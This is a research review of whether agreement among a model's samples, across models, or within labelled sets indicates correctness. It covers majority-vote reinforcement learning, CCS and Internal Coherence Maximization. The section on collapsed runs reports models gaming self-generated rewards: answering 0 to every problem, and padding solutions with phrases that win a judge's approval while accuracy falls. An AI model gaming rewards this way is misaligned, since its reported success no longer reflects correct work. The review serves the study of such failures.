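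Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, the number rose from 50 to 1,768. Confident correct answers also became more common, but the share of confident answers that were wrong still rose, by the paper's counts, from 3% to 4% in the base models to between about 10% and 25% in the post-trained ones. Part of the increase in the number of confident errors came from the chat format that post-trained models use. When the researchers removed the format in three of the models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base versions.

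Resampling didn't expose most of these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had answered confidently but wrongly, and in 68.4% of cases the model repeated the same false answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. Voting over ten samples removed only 6.8% of confident errors in a test on one Llama model.

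A model can make confident errors even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly and put harmless text in front of them, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then got some of the questions wrong. Even with the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, 10% to 40% of the errors counted as certain. This held for semantic entropy and for two measures based on the probabilities of single words.

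### Tests on newer models

Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, partly because probes require access to a model's internals. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested larger commercial models. In a graduate course, 53 students drew a total of 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question.

Agreement predicted correctness weakly in every comparison, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model's samples agreed with each other the most, but it was no more accurate than the mid-sized model. On 77% of its GPQA results, at least 80% of its samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the corresponding error rate for the mid-sized model to 28%.

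Ding then ran a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 36% of the time for Opus 4.7, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. These numbers are rough, and Ding notes that the answer key may be wrong for a few GPQA questions, which would make the models look worse than they are.

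Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the largest GPT-4.1 model kept the same majority answer across all orderings on only 56% of the questions, and the middle-sized model did so on 35%. A developer can run this test without knowing the right answers, and it exposes errors that resampling the same prompt would miss.

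Agreement was more useful for reducing the number of samples. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples than always taking 50, with the same error rate.

Models also have trouble picking the best of their own answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer among eight samples on 54.7% of 86 AIME problems, but chose a correct one on only 41.9% when it used its own judgment. Gemini-3.5-flash showed a similar gap. The newest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.5-flash and Opus 4.7, are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

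### The consistency dilemma

Mancoridis and Hitzig studied a different kind of agreement, between what a model writes and how it later judges what it wrote. In one of their tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. If it picks another option, it is inconsistent. They ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement.

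They compared these scores with how often each model repeated known medical mistakes about each concept. Language models had made these mistakes, and physicians had confirmed that they were wrong. More consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for accuracy on a standard medical exam. The authors estimate that a model scoring 0.1 higher on consistency has about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want consistent models for systems that review their own work.

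The evidence for the dilemma is weaker than 440 data points would suggest, because the pattern appears only when the ten models are compared with each other. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The association also weakened substantially without one test, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Many of the medical mistakes were omissions, such as failing to mention when a patient needs urgent care, so the study may mostly show that models which accept incomplete reasoning also give incomplete advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig add that some models may tend to say yes, which their tests would count as consistency.

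### Asking a different model

If a model repeats its own errors, a developer can ask another model instead. Tan and colleagues did this with a cross-model probe. They gave the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's activations. The final error score is a weighted average of the two probes:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}.$$

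For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. Verifiers that were larger or from a different family helped more. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the 3B model from the same family barely changed the AUROC, while Llama-3.1-70B raised it from 0.87 to 0.95.

The method needs labelled examples, so some of its information comes from reference answers. It generalises to new material, but less well. When the researchers trained the Llama-3.1-8B probes on TriviaQA and tested them on SciQ, the second model raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83.

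Tan and colleagues say the improvement occurs because self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. They counted how many of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors another model also made in every sample. The share ranged from 5.4% (Llama-3.1-70B on TriviaQA) to 28.7% (Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ).

Other researchers report much higher figures. Zhang and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 language models, in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Haiku, 10 of 14 for Sonnet and 6 of 12 for Opus. Given how often each model picked each letter, they would have agreed by chance in 27% to 38% of cases. The difference from chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

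These results are percentages of different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose model A gets 300 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong. Model B also gets 120 of those 300 wrong, and on 72 of the 120 it chooses the same wrong option as A. Kim and colleagues would divide 72 by 120, as would Ding, and report an overlap of 60%. Tan and colleagues would divide 72 by 300 and report 24%. Their figure would probably be even lower, because they counted an error as shared only if the other model repeated it in every sample, and their questions had no fixed options, which leaves more ways to be wrong.

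A developer who accepts an answer whenever A and B agree needs a third number, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose B is right on 595 of the 700 questions that A gets right, and gives the same wrong answer as A on another 72. The models then agree on 667 questions, and 11% of their shared answers are wrong. That is well below A's own error rate of 30%. But if the two models made errors independently and spread them evenly over three wrong options, only about 4% of the shared answers would be wrong.

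## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Majority voting picks one of a model's answers and leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model on the winning answer. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each answer a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually depends on a known correct answer. In 2025 Yuxin Zuo and colleagues replaced the known answer with a majority vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on the test questions without the correct answers.

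For each question, the program samples a group of answers and uses the most common one as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and updates the model to make answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. One update normally combines many questions.

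### One question on its own

Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, and B is correct. In a typical group of ten samples, A wins the vote. The average reward is 0.5, so each A gets +0.5 and every other answer, including the correct one, gets −0.5. The update makes A more common, so A is more likely to win the next vote.

Suppose also that each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability. With a step size of 1, an update adds to each logit the answer's share of the samples times its adjusted reward. That is +0.25 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.10 for C. If the samples always match the probabilities exactly, repeated updates give these results:

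| Updates | A (wrong), majority reward | B (right), majority reward | B (right), true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general result that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Their proof shows only that this probability keeps rising and can't exceed 1, which doesn't rule out its levelling off at 0.8, for example. The conclusion still holds, because the update shrinks to zero only as the probability approaches 1.

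For simplicity, the proof assumes that the most likely answer wins every vote, that no penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and that each answer has its own logit. In a real network, all answers to all questions depend on the same parameters.

### Accuracy can still rise

In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, majority-vote training worked about as well as training on true labels. They trained three models on mathematics problems and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The models scored 47.0%, 63.6% and 76.4% before training; 51.0%, 67.8% and 78.2% after majority-vote training; and 51.8%, 67.4% and 78.2% after training with one standard method that used true labels.

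TTRL produced a larger gain. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), it raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, with 64 samples per question. The majority answer must therefore have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 problems. Updates from other questions must have helped, because training that only pushed each question towards its own most common answer would have left the majority answers unchanged.

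True labels can still be much better. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of test questions, once with majority votes and once with the true answers:

| Test questions | Before training | Majority votes | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

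The last column is an upper limit, since that model trained on the test answers. On AIME, agreement among the samples rose much faster when the model was rewarded for matching the majority vote than when it was rewarded for matching the true answer. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125, after agreement had reached its maximum.

### Runs that collapsed

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested majority-vote rewards on several small models. Only a model specialised in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, made lasting gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

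By step 846, that model was giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. One of the two examples in the paper asks how to prepare a sucrose solution, and the model's reasoning correctly reaches 68.4 grams. The other asks for the top speed of a wheel, and the reasoning contains the correct formula. Both responses end with 0 and earned the full reward because all the other samples ended with 0 too. Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a model could satisfy a majority vote this way.

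Majority-vote training can't undo such a collapse. When all the samples agree, every reward equals the group average and the update is zero. The same happens with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted, where a model always gets a question wrong in the same way, so majority voting neither directly strengthens these errors nor corrects them.

Whether a model gained from majority-vote rewards seemed to depend on its earlier training. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Majority-vote rewards then improved the model, but they did not help when the fine-tuning used the same problems with only the final solutions.

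*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) replaced the vote with a judge model's approval. The judge saw a solution to a school mathematics problem and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability that it would reply "Yes". When the model judged its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as with true labels. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Using several different models as judges doesn't necessarily prevent such a collapse.

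Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the approval of four judges: the model itself and three fixed models from other developers. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the model found wrong solutions that most judges approved. As with Lewis's witnesses, agreement among judges is weak evidence if they share errors.

A small amount of ground truth did help. When the judge saw the correct answer in 10% of cases, accuracy stayed stable, and at 1% it declined only slightly. This may be partly because the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to "Yes". That probability is tiny when the judge can see that an answer is wrong, so the few checked cases can produce very large differences in reward.

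### Why wrong labels can cancel

The collapses are easy to explain by looking at a single question, but the successes are harder. Wilson and colleagues addressed the successes in October 2026 by studying the combined update from a whole batch of questions.

Each question in a training batch contributes to the update of the model's parameters, but that contribution has little effect on the model's output on the same question. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, it accounted for only 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in that output in two Qwen3 models, and 0.83% in a Llama model. The rest came from the other questions in the batch.

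In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimated that the combined majority-vote update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

Wrong labels can therefore do little harm if their effects point in unrelated directions. A hundred errors of equal size add up to about ten times the size of one error if their directions are unrelated, but to a hundred times if they all point in the same direction.

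### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the update that true labels would give on the same answers:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp.$$

Here $G_{\text{gold}}$ is the true-label update and $E_\perp$ is at right angles to it. The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the true-label update that is missing. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{gold}}$, and it changes what the model learns. For a batch of $B$ questions, misdirection $R_\perp$ satisfies

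$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong label, $s_e$ is the typical size of the sideways error from one mislabelled question, and $s_g$ is the typical size of one question's true-label update. The quantity $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors from different questions line up on average, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the true-label updates.

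If the errors are unrelated, $\rho_e$ is zero and misdirection vanishes as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If the errors share a direction, misdirection can't fall below a floor of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, $\rho_g$ is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage. The angle between the majority-vote update and the true-label update is then:

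| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 25,600 | 1.6° | 22° |

A hundred times as many questions almost eliminates the first angle but barely changes the second.

### Measurements on five models

To find out which kind of error majority votes produce, Wilson and colleagues compared updates by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Even two true-label updates differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers split the questions into halves and calculated

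$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

$X$ is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the true-label update on the other. $Y$ is the cosine between the two halves' true-label updates, and $Z$ is the cosine between their majority-vote updates. The result estimates what the cosine would be with unlimited questions. Sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

| Model | True labels on both halves ($Y$) | Majority votes against true labels ($X$) | $c_\infty$ (95% interval) |
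|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

In all five models, majority votes and true labels gave the same expected update direction, within the margin of error. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from different questions lined up no more than the updates from a random reward did.

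The researchers then corrupted the true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers in two ways. They flipped the rewards of either randomly chosen answers or about the same number chosen by length, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Share of rewards flipped | $c_\infty$, random flips | $c_\infty$, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
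| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips of up to 30% preserved the direction of the expected update, although the update at 30% was too noisy for the researchers to give an interval. Flipping the same share by length turned the expected update about 97° away from the correct direction.

The result for random flips follows from algebra. If a reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value is $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the group average removes the constant, so the expected update keeps its direction and is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. The measurements on real majority votes are more informative because a model's own errors could have been related.

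In a harsher test, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answers. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models learned about as well as before. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong, but Llama models did worse once 50% were wrong. So a model can tolerate many wrong labels even when they match its own mistakes, but how many depends on the model.

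Wilson and colleagues took all their measurements in mathematics. They expect majority votes to fail where one misconception affects many questions, but they did not test this. A model that answers 0 to everything would be an extreme case, because all its errors are the same.

### Equal steps with different results

Training on majority votes and training on true labels can move a model in the same direction at each step and still produce different results. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of label and tested it on MATH-500 after 20 steps. The accuracy of a single sampled answer rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and 26.2 with true labels. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points with majority votes, from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true labels raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give its existing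 majority answer more often.

Training did correct some wrong majority answers. Of 66 hard test problems where the majority answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct one after training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

Noise in single updates doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two kinds of training, because doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close it. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, and over the nine steps measured they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. The researchers trained only this model. Other work has found that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the training results may not hold for other model families.

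### Early lock-in

In *The Race Is Decided Early!* (November 2026), Hwang, Park and colleagues examine how a model settles on one answer to each question. They count a question as locked in when one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the question sets they trained on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer ever overtook the winner.

The answer that starts out likeliest doesn't always win. In a vote of five samples, a right answer with probability 0.55 loses to a wrong one with probability 0.45 about 41% of the time. A few such losses early in training can give the wrong answer a lead, and the reward then widens it. If each answer has its own logit, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

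$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\zeta_0$ is the leader's initial advantage in logits, $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In one of their examples, with eight samples per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, a step a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the outcome more predictable, but they favour the initial leader even when it is wrong.

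In a real network, changing one answer's logit also changes the others. As unpopular answers lose probability, they can lower the logit of whichever leading answer shares more parameters with them, so the answer that starts in second place can be the most likely to win. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training three models on multiple-choice questions. Their simulations predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards, even when up to 64 questions shared the same parameters.

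These findings are compatible with Wilson and colleagues' because updates can point in the right direction on average while the model settles on wrong answers to some questions. How often a question repeats probably matters too. Wilson and colleagues' 20 training steps used 5,120 questions from a pool of about 29,000, so no question had to appear twice. When a question keeps repeating, a wrong answer that has become the most common one earns the reward each time, so the errors from that question keep pushing the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues name repeated questions as a case where majority votes should fail.

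Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The gap between majority votes and true answers was 41 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, and 10 points on MATH-500. But the AIME questions are also much harder, so the model started with more wrong majorities. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to vary how often the questions repeat while keeping their difficulty the same.

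## Choosing labels by how well they fit together

Majority voting picks a label for each question separately. Other methods label a whole set of examples together, choosing labels that fit one another. These methods are meant to find out what a model knows about questions that people can't grade.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* why ordinary training may not bring this knowledge out. A model trained to imitate people can copy their mistakes, and one trained on their ratings can make errors that the raters don't notice. Either model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, may still contain the right answer. Researchers call attempts to extract such answers without labels "unsupervised elicitation".

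### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". A program records the model's activations on each text. It then subtracts the average for all "Yes" texts from the "Yes" activations, and does the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. A probe converts each result into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

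$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two classes means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

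The method assumes that few features other than truth satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them. For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Setting $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero.

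A simple probe might not represent such a feature, and training might not find it. So the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

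CCS also made predictions similar to those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most and has no consistency condition. Both methods seem to find whichever feature stands out most in the activations, which is sometimes truth.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a more demanding test of fit. ICM labels each statement in a set True or False and scores the labeled set as a whole.

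The main part of the score is mutual predictability. A program shows a base model all the statements with their labels except one, then asks for the missing label and records the probability of the label currently in the set. It does this for every statement and adds up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled statements}).$$

The program also counts logical contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, such as two different answers to one sum that both have the label True. The total score is

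$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of mutual predictability. Without the second term, labelling everything True could score well, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

A set of 2,000 statements has $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, so ICM searches for a good one step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
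2. It picks a statement and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent labels for the two statements involved and chooses the pair with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often when the fall is large or the search is far along.

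The search can return to a statement and change its label. It took two to four steps per statement on average. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the final labels.

### Four statements with two good labellings

Suppose the statements are:

1. Goldfish can remember things for months.
2. Goldfish forget everything within seconds.
3. Lightning can strike the same place twice.
4. Lightning never strikes the same place twice.

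Statements 1 and 3 are true. Some people believe 2 and 4 instead. Suppose the model considers three rules that could explain the labels: they mark what is true, they mark what these people believe, or they are all True. It gives the rules equal weight at first and expects each label to follow the rule with probability 0.9. It then uses Bayes's theorem to predict each label from the other three. With $\alpha = 1$, natural logarithms and one point off for each contradictory pair, the scores are:

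| Labelling | Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is true | True, False, True, False | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| What the group believes | False, True, False, True | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| True about goldfish, false about lightning | True, False, False, True | −6.71 | 0 | −6.71 |
| Everything true | True, True, True, True | −0.79 | 2 | −2.79 |

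The score heavily penalises a mixture of truth and myth, but it gives the myths the same rank as the truth. The random labels at the start could determine which one the search finds.

In a large set, the initial weights hardly matter because the other labels already show which rule applies. The result depends mainly on how confidently the model can apply each rule. Suppose it predicts each of the group's beliefs with probability 0.95 and each true label with probability 0.9. For 2,000 statements, the group's labels score about −103 and the true labels about −211, so a perfect search would choose the group's labels. This could happen on questions that people can't grade, if a model was trained on a lot of text about what people think the answer is and little that would reveal the right one.

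### Results on three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks. In GSM8K verification, the model decides whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues used Llama base models with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two tasks.

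| Task | Base model, no examples | CCS | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels for TruthfulQA come from the benchmark itself. For GSM8K, language models wrote the solutions, and the researchers labelled them by checking the final answers and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the steps against the benchmark's worked solutions. For Alpaca, one person judged each training example to give the reference labels, while the test labels are majority votes of four people. On Alpaca, therefore, ICM predicted majority judgments better than training on individual judgments did.

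ICM mostly found the truth on TruthfulQA, even though the dataset resembles the example with goldfish and lightning. With the 8B model, it did only moderately worse when all the starting labels were wrong. So truth seems to have been a much easier rule for the models to follow on these questions than popular error.

ICM failed when the researchers chose an arbitrary rule for judging poems. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. ICM finds a rule that the model already associates with the task, which may not be the one the developer has in mind.

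### What simple baselines recover

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined where the gains come from. Putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt was enough on its own to recover 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a base model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about which statements are true, but the examples still show the model the task and the answer format.

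Their best simple method labels some examples, corrects contradictions and uses the results as examples for the next round. It recovered 83% to 100% of the gap, and 91% to 99% of a similar gap when they used the labels for fine-tuning. On Alpaca, using one randomly labeled example scored within a percentage point of using several correctly labeled ones. It is therefore hard to show on these benchmarks that ICM's elaborate search is necessary.

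The gains also depended on the size of the training set. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, true labels added roughly another ten percentage points. The simple methods improved less, and some fell to 50–55%. They did not test ICM at that size.

They also found that the true labels leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment through ICM's consistency rule, which required two answers to a question to get the same label if their true labels matched and opposite labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked false, so the rule forces all four to share a label. A model that knows London is a capital can then label Saint Petersburg correctly without knowing anything about it. The 90.9% is therefore partly due to information from the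 true labels.

The team also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. A developer with no true labels wouldn't know to stop at 75%.

### Three harder tests

Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the ICM paper, worked on that study and on a more demanding one published in February 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues). The later study tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on data with features that the usual benchmarks lack. It replaced ICM with bootstrapped prompting, a related method that needs less compute and feeds the model's own labels back in as examples, so its results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

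The researchers gave a Llama 8B model one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. They added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This feature was more salient than truth, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

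They also used LIAR, a set of political statements labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, where the two labels are unrelated. When the prompt asked whether each statement was correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA directions, but these failed on another dataset. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, their labels followed how toxic it was instead.

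*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed repairing CCS by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. This did not appreciably improve accuracy in the test with the professor.

Unbalanced data should be a problem for CCS. Someone looking for malicious code, for instance, may have thousands of safe examples and almost no malicious ones. If every claim in the training set is true, every text that affirms a claim is true and every text that denies one is false. Subtracting the average for each group should then remove the information about truth along with the effect of the word that affirms or denies the claim.

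CCS and PCA got worse on GSM8K when all the training solutions were correct but, surprisingly, did as well as before, or better, when all were incorrect. A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only one method had an AUROC above 0.75. It was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, rather than on the unbalanced data. Its AUROC was 0.87 with a 70B model but only 0.67 with an 8B model.

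**Questions without a definite answer.** The third dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured what share of the variance in scores came from differences among the mathematics solutions. A method that is equally confident on both kinds of question would get 50%, and an ideal method would get close to 100%. Every method without labels for the task was below 60%, though some did well on the mathematics.

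CCS scored badly partly because it learned to tell mathematics from politics, an artefact of mixing two such different datasets. The failure of bootstrapped prompting is more worrying. In a blog post on the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels fit together well, as the myths about goldfish and lightning did, but here there was no correct set of labels.

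### Coherence as compression

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues defend these methods in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log-probability that a model gives to the whole set when it reads the answers one after another:

$$\chi(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but the model predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. The quantity $-\chi$ is the number of bits needed to store the answers using the model's predictions. Answers that follow a few general rules take fewer bits than a list of unrelated claims, so maximising coherence favours simple explanations.

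Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that fits $N$ correctly labelled examples while also favouring coherent answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi(\text{correct answers}) + \log_2 e.$$

With 10,000 labelled examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the method is at least 79% accurate if the model needs 100 bits to store all the correct answers. If it needs 5,000 bits, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The result therefore helps only if the correct answers are already coherent according to the pretrained model. It also relies on labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone does equally well, and support this with a heuristic argument.

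Even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities can lose accuracy by choosing the most coherent answers. In one of their examples, a model guesses which sauces someone puts on a burger and fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer because it has a probability of 0.3, and no other combination exceeds 0.175. But mustard on the burger has a total probability of 0.35, and so does ketchup on the fries. Guessing those two would get 0.7 answers right on average, compared with 0.6 for guessing mayonnaise twice.

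Qiu and colleagues reply to the isolation objection that a conspiracy theory may be internally consistent but conflicts with much of what the model read in pretraining. They accept that the search may settle on a coherent falsehood if the correct answers are less coherent than the model's average response. But this can also happen when the correct answers are more coherent than average. In the example with four statements, both the true labels and the myths are more coherent than average. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining provides enough information to single out one best set of answers.

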